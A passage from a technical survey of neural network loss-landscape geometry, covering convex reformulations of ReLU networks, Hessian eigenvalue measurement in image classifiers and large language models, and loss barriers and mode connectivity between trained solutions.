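Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, extend this idea to two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the $n$ training inputs. A neuron with weights $u$ is on for some of these inputs and off for the others, and a diagonal matrix $D$ of ones and zeros records this activation pattern. For a fixed pattern the neuron's contribution to the outputs is $DXu\alpha$, which is linear in the product $z=\alpha u$. If $D_1,\dots,D_P$ are all the patterns that any $u$ can produce, the training problem becomes

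$$\min_{z_i^+,\,z_i^-}\ \frac12\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{P}D_iX(z_i^+-z_i^-)-y\Big\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(\lVert z_i^+\rVert+\lVert z_i^-\rVert\big)$$

subject to the linear constraints $(2D_i-I)Xz_i^\pm\ge0$, which ensure that each vector really produces its pattern. The vectors $z_i^+$ stand for neurons with positive output weights and $z_i^-$ for those with negative ones.

The problem is convex, and its minimum value equals that of the original problem if the network has at least $m^*$ neurons, where $m^* \le n+1$. Each non-zero vector $z$ in the solution becomes one neuron of an optimal network, with input weights $z/\sqrt{\lVert z\rVert}$ and output weight $\pm\sqrt{\lVert z\rVert}$. A convex solver is therefore guaranteed to find a global minimum, unlike gradient descent on the weights.

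The cost depends on the number of patterns. If the inputs span $r$ dimensions,

$$P\ \le\ 2\sum_{k=0}^{r-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

For 100 points in a plane, there are up to 200 ReLU activation patterns, and the convex problem has up to 800 variables and 40,000 constraints. For 1,000 points in ten dimensions, there are up to about $5\times10^{21}$ patterns. Pilanci and Ergen put the running time at $O(d^3r^3(n/r)^{3r})$, which is polynomial in the number of points $n$ for fixed data rank $r$ but exponential in $r$. They point out that no algorithm can avoid the exponential growth unless P = NP, even for two neurons.

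A practical alternative is to sample only some of the patterns. On 106 images from CIFAR-10, one sampled version reached a lower loss and a higher test accuracy than SGD, but its patterns included those of the network that SGD had already trained. An experiment on so few images is weak evidence about training at normal scale.

Later work has widened the range of networks and tried to reduce the cost:

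- *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) gives convex programs for some two- and three-layer convolutional networks that take polynomial time in all the parameters. Convolutional filters help because they are small. A $3\times3$ filter has $r=9$, although the bound of Pilanci and Ergen still grows like $n^{27}$ in that case.
- *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) points out that far fewer patterns are possible if most weights are zero, which makes exact convex training feasible on larger data sets.
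- *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) builds its program from a chosen collection of patterns and gives conditions under which the result is still optimal for ordinary weight decay.
- *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) uses two-layer convex networks for preference fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model to people's choices between answers.

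A convex problem can still be hard to solve. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) reformulates the training of linear networks as a completely positive program, a type of problem that is convex but NP-hard in general.

None of these results makes the loss convex in the weights. The map from weights to the new variables multiplies weights together, so a straight line in the new variables corresponds to a curved path in weight space. The two-weight loss still has a saddle point at $a=b=0$, where gradient descent can stall, even though the convex function of $p$ has a non-zero slope on either side of $p=0$.

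The width of the network also matters, because averaging two solutions of the convex problem generally produces one that uses the patterns of both and so needs more neurons. Networks of a fixed width correspond to solutions with a limited number of non-zero vectors, and these do not form a convex set. Pilanci and Ergen fitted five data points with 8, 15 and 50 neurons, running SGD from ten random starting points at each width. At small widths some runs got stuck above the minimum, and the share that reached it grew with the width. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues prove that for networks with at least $n+1$ neurons, there is a continuous path from any weights to any global minimiser along which the loss never rises. The path may bend, and gradient descent need not follow it.

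### Convexity in the distribution of neurons

A different change of variables describes a network by how its neurons are distributed over the possible weights, without keeping track of each neuron. If $\mu$ is this distribution, with negative values for neurons whose output weight is negative, the network's output is

$$f(x)=\int\max(0,\langle u,x\rangle)\,d\mu(u)$$

which is linear in $\mu$. Any loss that is convex in the outputs is therefore convex in $\mu$, whatever the activation function. Weight decay becomes a penalty on the total mass of $\mu$, which is convex too. Pilanci and Ergen use this problem as a step in their proof, and it always has a solution with at most $n+1$ neurons. Finding it is another matter. They cite earlier work by Francis Bach in which adding even one neuron requires solving a non-convex problem with no known efficient algorithm.

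Averaging two distributions is different from averaging weights. For the two-weight loss, averaging the weights of the minimisers $(2,\frac12)$ and $(\frac12,2)$ raises the output above 1. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a network with both neurons, each counted half, and its output is still 1.

Convexity in $\mu$ does not carry over directly to training, because gradient descent moves neurons in weight space and cannot replace one distribution by a mixture. In 2018, Mei and colleagues, and Chizat and Bach, analysed the training of such networks in the limit of infinite width, where the neurons behave like a flowing mass. Zhou and colleagues explain that, unlike linearised training, this approach allows neurons to travel far from their starting points. However, its theorems often require infinitely many neurons, or a number exponential in the relevant parameters.

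In later work, Chizat adds a penalty and proves that the PL condition holds once the loss is small. Zhou and colleagues object that the proof requires certain kernels to be positive definite, which is hard to verify for neural networks, and that these kernels become degenerate as the penalty goes to zero.

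## Measured curvature at the end of training

The theorems so far cover networks with one hidden layer, networks far wider than usual, or points where the loss is exactly zero. Practitioners train other networks and stop before the loss reaches zero. To measure the curvature where training stops, researchers compute eigenvalues of the Hessian of the loss at the final weights.

### Measuring a matrix too large to store

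The Hessian $H$ of a network with $m$ weights has $m^2$ entries. For a network with 3.3 million weights, Alain, Le Roux and Manzagol (2019), in *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks*, put the storage at about 20 terabytes. Practical methods therefore never write the matrix down and only multiply it by vectors, using the identity

$$Hv=\nabla_w\,\langle\nabla L(w),\,v\rangle$$

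A program can multiply the Hessian by a fixed vector $v$ by computing the gradient, taking its inner product with $v$, and differentiating the result. Barak Pearlmutter introduced this method to machine learning in 1994, and it takes only a few times as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

The second differentiation is awkward when a model's weights are spread over many processors. Finite differences avoid it by comparing the gradients at two nearby points:

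$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla L(w+\varepsilon v)-\nabla L(w-\varepsilon v)}{2\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is too large, higher derivatives distort the result, and if it is too small, rounding errors dominate. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, tested this on a language model with 160 million weights. Isolated eigenvalues appeared for $\varepsilon$ between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-3}$, but at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-2}$ the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix.

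The simplest use of these products is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random vector by $H$, rescaling it each time. The component along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue grows fastest. If the second-largest is 90% as large, about 44 products shrink its component a hundredfold relative to the first. *Taming Curvature* (2026) speeds this up by starting from the eigenvector of the previous training step, so the estimate can follow the top eigenvalue while a large transformer trains. Subtracting the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of $H$ and running power iteration again gives the most negative eigenvalue.

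The Lanczos algorithm estimates the whole distribution of eigenvalues. From a random unit vector $v$ it builds $k$ perpendicular vectors that span $v, Hv,\dots,H^{k-1}v$, and it restricts $H$ to them. This gives a $k\times k$ matrix whose eigenvalues $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k$ are easy to compute. Each $\ell_i$ gets a weight $\omega_i$, the squared first entry of its eigenvector in the small matrix. The weights add up to 1, and

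$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}g(\lambda_j)\ \approx\ \sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,g(\ell_i)$$

where $\lambda_j$ are the true eigenvalues. For polynomials $g$ of degree up to $2k-1$, the right-hand side equals $v^\top g(H)v$ exactly, and averaging over random vectors $v$ gives the left-hand side. The $k$ values and weights therefore act as a coarse histogram of all $m$ eigenvalues. The method's name is stochastic Lanczos quadrature.

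Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, tested their method for estimating the density of Hessian eigenvalues on a network with 15,910 weights, small enough to compute every eigenvalue. With 90 steps and ten random vectors, the area between the estimated and exact density curves was 0.0012, and the area under each curve is 1. For an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, running the method with one random vector took about half as long as training the network.

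Such estimates lose some detail. Ghorbani and colleagues blur each eigenvalue into a bump with a standard deviation of about 0.003, so an eigenvalue of $-0.001$ disappears into the peak at zero. A run with few steps also resolves only the most prominent features. In exact arithmetic every $\ell_i$ lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $H$, so a short run can miss negative curvature but cannot produce a negative $\ell_i$ when $H$ has no negative eigenvalues.

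Rounding errors weaken that guarantee because the Lanczos vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and the algorithm then finds extra copies of the same eigenvalue, called ghosts. Ghorbani and colleagues prevent ghosts by storing all 90 vectors, each as large as the network, which took ten GPUs for CIFAR-10. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, accepts the ghosts and keeps only three vectors, which needs one GPU.

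Measured curvature also depends on the data used. The Hessian is an average over examples, and researchers often compute it on a small subset. The largest eigenvalue of an average of matrices is at most the average of their largest eigenvalues, and the smallest is at least the average of their smallest. A small random subset therefore gives, on average, a top eigenvalue that is too high and a bottom eigenvalue that is too low, which exaggerates negative curvature. Alain and colleagues used 5% of the training set and checked that the subset's ten largest and ten smallest eigenvalues were close to those of the full set.

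Measuring each layer separately would take less computation, but it can miss negative curvature completely. For the two-weight loss $\frac12(ab-1)^2$, the curvature is $b^2$ in $a$ alone and $a^2$ in $b$ alone, and neither is ever negative. Any negative curvature comes from the Hessian entry $2ab-1$ that links the two weights. In a language model with 600 million weights and 28 layers, Granziol and Juarev found that Hessian products that ignore the links between layers had an average relative error of 0.94 compared with the full products.

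### A bulk near zero and a few large outliers

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun computed every Hessian eigenvalue for some very small networks. They trained on 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits with full-batch gradient descent. At the end of training, nearly all eigenvalues were in a narrow bulk around zero, and a few large positive ones lay outside it. Widening the network only sharpened the peak at zero. In a simpler test, with two clusters of points in the plane and networks of 18 to 434 weights, two eigenvalues lay outside the bulk. Both were larger when the clusters overlapped.

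Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, proposed that the number of outlier eigenvalues equals the number of classes. They trained small networks on artificial data with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters. For ReLU networks trained with gradient descent, counting the eigenvalues above the bend in the ranked plot gave 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers, while counting those above the largest gap gave 3, 6, 11, 4 and 50. For tanh networks, the largest-gap rule gave only 2 or 3 outliers for every number of classes up to 20. The pattern therefore holds for ReLU networks, but the exact count depends on the cutoff rule.

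Papyan confirmed the pattern at a realistic size, on VGG11, a convolutional network with 28 million weights. The outliers come from the Gauss-Newton matrix. Examples of the same class tend to have similar gradients, which add up along roughly one direction per class. When Papyan subtracted a matrix built from one averaged gradient per class, the outliers disappeared from the Gauss-Newton matrix.

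The outliers also depend on the architecture. Ghorbani and colleagues found them in networks without batch normalisation, a layer that rescales signals using the statistics of the current batch, and found almost none in networks with it. Papyan found outliers in networks that did use batch normalisation, so the two findings do not fully agree. Ghorbani and colleagues also built two nearly identical networks that had almost the same largest eigenvalue but trained at very different speeds. The largest eigenvalue alone therefore cannot predict training speed, even though convex theory uses it to set the learning rate.

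Over-parameterisation alone explains much of the bulk of eigenvalues near zero, because the Gauss-Newton matrix then has no curvature in most directions. The theorems about curved solution sets predict these eigenvalues, which are not evidence of a convex bowl.

### The negative eigenvalues that remain

At random initialisation the Hessian has large negative eigenvalues. Ghorbani and colleagues found that these vanished within the first 1% of training steps in networks with up to tens of millions of weights, trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Small negative eigenvalues last much longer. Sagun and colleagues trained far past the point where the loss stopped improving noticeably and still found negative eigenvalues, orders of magnitude smaller than the largest positive ones. They concluded that the algorithm "didn't locate a local minimum, yet". Papyan also sometimes found negative eigenvalues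 after training VGG11 for hundreds of epochs with a carefully chosen learning rate that was lowered twice.

*How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) gives some evidence that this remaining negative curvature is simply a result of stopping training early. In its local model of the loss, the negative eigenvalues are zero at the minimum and grow in proportion to the training loss away from it. In its experiments, the sum of the negative eigenvalues was linear in the loss.

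For the squared loss, negative curvature should become small relative to positive curvature as training proceeds, because the prediction errors vanish and the Gauss-Newton matrix does not. With cross-entropy, this need not happen. In a two-class example where the network gives the correct class a probability $p$ close to 1, the loss is $-\log p$, its first derivative with respect to the output has size $1-p$, and its second derivative is $p(1-p)$. All three are approximately $1-p$. The first derivative multiplies the term that can be negative and the second derivative multiplies the Gauss-Newton matrix, so both terms shrink at about the same rate.

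Sagun and colleagues had argued that the error term can be ignored late in training, which would leave only the Gauss-Newton matrix, with no negative eigenvalues. Papyan measured the two terms separately and found that the error term was never negligible. On CIFAR-10 the Gauss-Newton matrix grew during the first epochs, peaked about when the training error stopped falling quickly, and then shrank until it was negligible next to the error term. Most of the bulk also came from the error term, whose spectrum on test data was almost perfectly symmetric around zero. The surface looks nearly convex because of a few outliers, but most of the remaining directions get their curvature from the error term, whose eigenvalues can have either sign.

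The negative directions also behave differently from the positive ones. Alain and colleagues trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on MNIST, and studied the eigenvectors at both ends of the spectrum:

- The direction of largest curvature at one training step still had large curvature thousands of steps later. The most negative direction at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps.
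- Along the top eigenvector, a quadratic matched the true loss fairly well even for large steps. Along the bottom one it failed once the step, measured in multiples of the gradient's component in that direction, exceeded about 0.05.
- A quadratic fitted over a longer stretch always had higher curvature than the Hessian gave, especially in the negative directions. The surface there bends down locally and flattens or turns up further out.

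These results come from one small network, and the authors say openly that they may not hold for others.

### Language models with billions of weights

Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, extended the measurements to a much larger scale by releasing software that splits the second-derivative computation across several GPUs and applying it to a language model with 70 billion weights, a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained further. On a quarter of wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, ten Lanczos steps gave eigenvalue estimates from about $-82{,}000$ to $+21{,}000$. On 1% of a news collection, the range was $-72{,}000$ to $+24{,}000$. All but about a billionth of the spectral weight was at a single value near zero. The two lowest estimates on wikitext, $-82{,}222$ and $-81{,}375$, are so close that one may be a spurious copy of the other.

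Here the most negative eigenvalue is three to four times as large in magnitude as the most positive one, the reverse of the pattern in image classifiers. Granziol calls this strange for a trained model, because moving in the direction of that negative eigenvalue should lower the loss a lot.

An experiment in the same paper used a 12-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of language models trained on a public 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. Large negative eigenvalues appeared on a small sample of the Pile and disappeared on a larger one. On text that Granziol describes as outside the training data, a larger sample made all eigenvalues smaller, but the large negative ones remained. These results suggest that part of the negative curvature was an artefact of small samples, and part came from measuring a loss that training had never minimised.

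Granziol and Juarev then estimated the Hessian spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion weights. Each processor shifts its own share of the weights by $\pm\varepsilon v$, and two ordinary gradient computations then give the product $Hv$ without any processor collecting the full set of weights. On a model with 32 billion weights, this was about four times as fast as the earlier software. The spectrum, the first estimated for a language model of that size, has what they call "extremely large negative eigenvalues".

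The measurement used only ten Lanczos steps, without reorthogonalising the vectors, and a finite-difference step of $10^{-4}$. The authors expect rounding errors to have little effect because the run was so short. The text was sequences of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) from wikitext-2, a small version of the same collection. OpenAI has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company knows how this text relates to it. The authors lacked the resources to repeat the run with different amounts of data, which is the test that mattered for Pythia.

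They interpret the result as a sign that the model has not memorised this text, since steep directions of descent remain. They also speculate about a link to hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things fluently. They call the plot "only indicative".

If the Hessian products are accurate, the negative eigenvalues in the plot show that the loss on this sample curves downwards in some directions at these weights, because a short Lanczos run cannot create negative eigenvalues. But 64 tokens give the model little context, which probably makes its prediction errors larger than on longer texts, and larger errors allow more negative curvature. The sample also does not represent the loss that OpenAI minimised. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked the training loss itself in pretraining runs of up to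 787 million weights. They found persistent negative curvature that was less than about a tenth of the largest eigenvalue in magnitude.

### Mainly positive and mainly negative spectra

Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, divides the most negative Hessian eigenvalue by the largest positive one. This ratio is near $-1$ at random initialisation, and training normally moves it towards zero. Gabdullin calls a spectrum mainly positive if the ratio is above $-0.6$, so the label can include networks whose strongest downward curvature is more than half their strongest upward curvature.

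Hessian spectra were mainly positive for a 20-layer residual network and a small vision transformer (a transformer that classifies images) under several standard optimisers, including with fine-tuning and with artificially varied training images. But under AdaHessian, an optimiser that rescales the gradient using estimates of the Hessian's diagonal, the vision transformer's spectrum changed from mainly positive at epoch 86 to mainly negative at epoch 87. This network's accuracy on images from a different data set was 49%, between the 43% and 54% it reached under the standard optimisers. A published vision transformer with 82% accuracy on a new version of the ImageNet test also had a mainly negative spectrum.

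Gabdullin blames two manipulations of the gradients. AdaHessian averages its curvature estimates over groups of 384 numbers in this transformer, and the published model's training limited the length of the gradient. Gabdullin concedes that the second explanation cannot be checked exactly. The Hessian at a given set of weights does not depend on how an optimiser processed the gradients, so such processing can matter only by leading the run to different weights. The jump between two consecutive epochs shows how much the sign pattern can change over a short stretch of training.

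Long training also shrinks the Hessian's eigenvalues. By epoch 450, all the eigenvalues for the vision transformer trained with AdamW, a widely used adaptive optimiser, were close to zero, though its accuracy had hardly changed. This is expected from the cross-entropy calculation above, because both terms of the Hessian shrink as the loss falls. Eigenvalues near zero may therefore only mean that the network has become very confident on its training set.

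### What a spectrum can settle

A measured Hessian spectrum describes the loss at one point for one data sample. If the Hessian has a clearly negative eigenvalue at $w$, the loss on that sample is not convex on any ball around $w$. But $w$ is then not a minimiser of that loss, so the spectrum does not show whether the loss is convex around a minimiser.

The two-weight loss shows that eigenvalues measured where a run stops can wrongly suggest either that a minimiser has no convex neighbourhood or that it has one. With a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1, the loss has a minimiser at $a=b=0.949$ and is convex on a ball around it, but if a run stops at $a=b=1.1$, the measured eigenvalues are 2.73 and $-0.11$. Without weight decay, no minimiser has a convex neighbourhood, but if a run stops at $a=b=0.95$, the measured eigenvalues are 1.71 and 0.10, both positive.

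The Hessian has no negative eigenvalues at any exact minimiser, so finding none there says little about local convexity. Evidence for local convexity would have to come from spectra at many points around the minimiser, in directions chosen to look for negative curvature, and there are too many directions to search them all. In many cases the search is unnecessary, because theorems about over-parameterised networks already prove that there is negative curvature near the minimiser.

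### How small is negligible

Researchers often call the negative eigenvalues small because they are a tenth or a thousandth of the largest one in magnitude. This comparison is reasonable for choosing a learning rate, because only positive curvature limits the step size.

Over many steps, the largest eigenvalue is the wrong yardstick. On a quadratic with curvature $-\gamma$ in some direction, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement in that direction by $1+\eta\gamma$. Suppose the learning rate is $\eta=1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest eigenvalue:

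| Negative curvature $\gamma$ | Growth per step | Steps to double |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta/10$ | 10% | 7 |
| $\beta/1{,}000$ | 0.1% | 693 |
| $\beta/1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.0001% | 693,000 |

In a run of 100,000 steps, the first two would matter a great deal and the third hardly at all. Negative curvature is negligible over a run only if $\eta\gamma$ times the number of steps is much less than 1. Cai and colleagues measured ratios below about a tenth, yet their quadratic model diverges at every learning rate, while the real training run remains stable. Real runs can do so because, as Alain and colleagues saw, the negative directions keep changing and the loss surface departs from the quadratic a short distance away.

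Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the many tiny eigenvalues in the bulk together account for a substantial part of the Hessian's total size, so they can matter even though each one is small.

To measure how much the loss could be lowered along directions of negative curvature, Alain and colleagues searched along every eigenvector they had computed, at each stage of training, for the step that lowered the loss most. Along directions of positive curvature, the best step was close to 1 divided by the eigenvalue, as convex theory prescribes. Along directions of negative curvature, the best step had no clear relation to the eigenvalue and was much longer than 1 divided by its absolute value.

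The possible improvement per direction was largest along directions of negative curvature. Directions of positive curvature were more numerous and had a larger total possible improvement, but that total declined during training. The possible improvement along negative directions stayed about the same, and the optimiser was not using it. Only the eigenvalues largest in absolute value could be computed, so the comparison leaves out the more than 99.99% of directions that have almost no curvature.

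## Slices of the loss surface between solutions

The Hessian describes the surface at a single point, but trained networks end up far from where they started and far from one another. Researchers therefore also plot the loss along chosen lines and planes. The simplest slice runs straight between two settings of the weights, $w_0$ and $w_1$:

$$\varphi(\alpha)=L\big((1-\alpha)w_0+\alpha w_1\big),\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

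If the loss is convex on a convex region that contains $w_0$ and $w_1$, then $\varphi(\alpha)$ never exceeds $(1-\alpha)L(w_0)+\alpha L(w_1)$. The barrier between the two points is the largest amount by which $\varphi(\alpha)$ exceeds this value. If the barrier is positive, the loss is not convex on any such region. A barrier of zero is not enough to show that the loss is convex on such a region, because it only constrains the loss along one line.

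### From the starting weights to the solution

Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, trained seven kinds of model and evaluated the training loss on the straight line from the random initial weights to the final weights. For fully connected networks on MNIST, the loss sloped smoothly down to the solution, and 200 points sampled along the line showed no small bumps. They called the shape "approximately convex" and suggested that a single coarse line search could train such a network if one knew the direction. However, the line crossed a low barrier near the start for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and a second local minimum with high error for a generative model. SGD had gone around this minimum.

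The same paper reproduces the main curves with the model $y=w_1w_2x$, trained to output 1 when $x=1$, which gives the two-weight loss again. On the line from the origin to $(1,1)$, where both weights equal $s$, the loss is $\frac12(s^2-1)^2$ and its second derivative is $6s^2-2$. This is negative until $s\approx0.58$, so the curve is concave for more than half of the way, even though the loss decreases all the way.

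A product of more weights has a longer plateau. With $D$ weights all equal to $s$, the loss $\frac12(s^D-1)^2$ is convex along the line from $s=0$ to $s=1$ only where $s^D\ge(D-1)/(2D-1)$. For $D=20$, this region is the last 3.5% of the line, and at $s=0.9$ the loss is still 77% of its starting value.

Larger networks do show plateaus of this kind. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, repeated the experiment and again found a convex shape on MNIST. For a 16-layer convolutional network (VGG-16) and a 20-layer residual network (ResNet-20) on CIFAR-10, the loss stayed near its initial value along most of the line. For a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, measured at 100 evenly spaced points, the loss did not drop until the solution itself. The product of weights is a rough model of these networks because it lacks skip connections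 and batch normalisation.

Frankle also drew lines to the final weights from later points in the same run:

| Network | Barrier appears at iteration | No barrier after iteration | Iterations in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | about 16 | 8,000 | 62,560 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | about 16 | 2,000 | 62,560 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | about 256 | 50,000 | 112,590 |

The ResNet-50 therefore trained for more than 40% of its run before the straight line from its current weights to its final weights was free of barriers. During most of that time, the loss cannot have been convex on any convex region containing both sets of weights. The measurements use the test loss, because evaluating the whole ImageNet training set would have taken too much compute, so the timings for the training loss may differ.

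A falling loss curve from the start to the solution also gives little information about the route that training took. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss falls just as steadily on the line from an unrelated random start to the same solution. Vlaar and Frankle (2022), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, tested whether the shape of the curve indicates how hard a problem is to optimise. In one experiment, summarised in Vlaar (2021), they started some layers from trained weights and the others from random ones. Test accuracy fell and the shape of the curve changed, but the two changes were uncorrelated.

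### Between separate solutions

Goodfellow and colleagues also joined two solutions from different random seeds and found a barrier between them. *The role of permutation invariance in linear mode connectivity of neural networks* (Entezari, Saukh and Neyshabur, 2022) describes such barriers as common.

One cause is that the order of the hidden neurons is arbitrary. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons, and a second solution is the same network with the neurons swapped. Halfway between the two, both neurons have the same averaged weights, so the network effectively has only one neuron.

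Two separate round bowls would have a ridge between them, so a barrier between two solutions does not show that the loss is non-convex near either one. Separately trained solutions are not in separate bowls, however, because simple curved or bent paths of low loss join them. Felix Draxler and colleagues, and independently Timur Garipov and colleagues, found these paths in 2018, and the property is called mode connectivity. Later theoretical work showed that such paths exist when a network has enough spare capacity.

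If two solutions are joined by a low curved path but separated by a barrier on the straight line between them, local convexity must fail somewhere. Suppose the loss stays below a level $c$ along the curve but exceeds $c$ somewhere on the straight line. Let $C$ be the connected set of weights with loss at most $c$ that contains the curve. If the loss were convex on some ball around every point of $C$, then $C$ would be convex near each of its points. By a classical theorem of Tietze and Nakajima, a closed, connected set with this property is convex. The straight line would then lie inside $C$, which contradicts the barrier. This argument shows only that convexity fails somewhere in $C$, not necessarily near either solution.

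Reordering the neurons of one solution can remove the loss barrier between it and another, an idea investigated by Entezari and colleagues. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) proves that, with high probability, a straight low-loss line connects two wide enough two-layer networks trained with SGD after a suitable reordering. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues found such lines in experiments with wide networks, but not with standard residual networks. A weaker conjecture for narrower networks is that some solutions have a straight low-loss line to every other solution, again after reordering.

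None of this makes the loss convex in the original weights. Reordering the neurons moves a solution to a different point in weight space, but the barrier between the two original points remains. At best, the surface consists of many copies of one large low-loss region, one for each ordering of the neurons.

### Runs that share a start

Barriers can disappear without any reordering if two runs share a starting point. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, traces this finding to Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter, who in 2019 trained two small networks from the same random weights on differently ordered data. The loss stayed low along the whole straight line between the trained networks, a property researchers call linear mode connectivity. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues extended the result to larger image classifiers by training one network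 briefly, copying it, and training the copies separately. Others found the same effect when the shared start was a model pre-trained on a different task, and in transformers trained on language.

This looks like what would happen if training entered a convex basin early and stayed there. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, tested that explanation by examining the convex hull of many sibling runs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Their procedure had five steps:

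1. Train a network for $k$ steps from random weights.
2. Make $P$ copies and train each to the end with its own data order.
3. Draw a random weighted average of the $P$ final networks, and find the final network nearest to it.
4. From that nearest network, move the same distance in a random direction.
5. Count how often the average, and how often the random move, has a lower training loss than the nearest network.

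They ran it on four tasks, all with a constant learning rate. In one, a five-layer network with sine activations reproduced the waveform of a piece by Bach. The other three classified CIFAR-10 images using LeNet, LeNet trained with momentum, and ResNet-20. In none of the four are the copies linearly connected if they separate at the random start.

On every task, once the split came late enough, the averages nearly always had lower loss than the nearest final network. Random moves of the same length almost always raised the loss. An early split was enough, often one made before the training loss had halved. The final networks were about as far from one another as each was from the split point, so the low-loss region is large compared with how far training moves the weights. It also has many dimensions. A singular value decomposition of the final weights of 300 LeNet copies gave no sign that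 the copies lay near a lower-dimensional space.

These results are consistent with a convex bowl. SGD with a constant learning rate keeps bouncing around the bottom, so each copy stops a little way up the side, and averaging cancels much of the scatter. If the copies scatter independently around the bottom of a quadratic bowl, the expected excess loss of the average of all $P$ copies is $1/P$ of the copies' mean expected excess loss.

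The test is less demanding than convexity, though, because it compares averages only with the nearest corner of the hull and does not check the convexity inequality between two points inside it. The averages also cluster near the centre of the hull. If the $P$ final networks are equally far from one another, a uniformly drawn average typically lies at $1/\sqrt{P+1}$ of the distance from the centre to a corner, which is 32% for $P = 9$ and 6% for $P = 300$.

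Non-convexity can also be too small to notice. On the two-weight loss, suppose two solutions on the curve $ab=1$ mirror each other across the line $a=b$, at distance $d$. The barrier on the straight line between them is $d^4/128$, which is about 0.15 at a distance of 2.1 and about 0.00001 at 0.2. Yet the loss is not convex in any neighbourhood of any solution on the curve.

Yunis raises a related objection, that any loss should look locally convex at a small enough scale, and answers that the copies are far apart. The proofs about over-parameterised minima show that the premise about local convexity is strictly false. But the objection is still reasonable in practice, because in the calculation halving the distance divides the barrier by 16. Large distances help to answer it only if the valley floor also bends noticeably over them.

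Yunis and colleagues then looked for a point in training where the surface becomes more convex. They computed the ratio of the smallest to the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which was negative almost throughout. In their plots, the ratio fell to about $-0.6$ for LeNet without momentum, but no lower than about $-0.04$ for the other three tasks. They also found that the loss halfway between two possible SGD updates was nearly always below the average of the losses at the two updates. Neither measure changed noticeably at the split time when the hulls first appeared.

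They therefore describe their evidence for local convexity cautiously, as "dichotomous". They consider the idea that training enters a convex basin and stays there "tenuous", because straight lines from early weights to the final ones cross barriers, as Frankle had found. In a short summary, Yunis and colleagues go further and write that optimisation "is not convex anywhere along the trajectory". The two findings are compatible if the copies travel separately into one shared valley that begins well beyond the split point.

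The copies in a hull also differ in their predictions. When the networks did not fit the training set perfectly, the share of examples that all copies classified correctly was well below the accuracy of each copy. In the thesis, Yunis links the hulls to the largest singular values of the weight matrices. The corresponding singular vectors settle early in training, and copies that can be averaged share them. Copies that branched from different starting runs did not share these vectors and had no low-loss line between them, even when they split at the same time and saw the data in the same order afterwards.

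### Random planes

The most familiar pictures of loss surfaces come from Hao Li and colleagues, who in 2018 plotted the loss over a plane through the trained weights, spanned by two random directions rescaled to match the size of the weights. *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* (Bu, Xu and Mao, 2026) cites these pictures as evidence that the landscape of residual networks is approximately locally convex, whereas Yunis and colleagues cite them as evidence that the landscape does not look convex on the scale of a training run.

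The first reading runs into a statistical problem. Take a loss with 1,000 weights whose Hessian has 900 eigenvalues of $+1$ and 100 of $-1$. Along a unit direction $v$ with components $v_i$ in the eigenvectors, the curvature is $\sum_i\lambda_iv_i^2$. For a random direction in $m$ dimensions,

$$\text{mean}=\bar\lambda,\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{2}{m+2}\Big(\overline{\lambda^2}-\bar\lambda^{\,2}\Big)$$

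where the bars denote averages over all eigenvalues. Here the mean is 0.80 and the variance is $2\times0.36/1002$, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03. A random line would have to be 30 standard deviations from the mean to show any downward curvature. Random planes look like bowls for the same reason, although the surface bends downwards in 100 independent directions.

The spectra of real classifiers are more uneven, but the problem persists. Suppose a network has a million weights, ten Hessian eigenvalues of 100, a thousand of $-0.1$ and the rest zero. A random line shows negative curvature only if it is nearly perpendicular to all ten steep directions, which happens about once in 6,000 tries. A random slice that bends downwards is strong evidence of non-convexity, since it suggests that the average eigenvalue is negative or close to zero. An upward bend gives almost no information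 about the individual directions. Plots along the direction of most negative curvature, like those of Allen-Zhu, Li and Song, avoid this problem.

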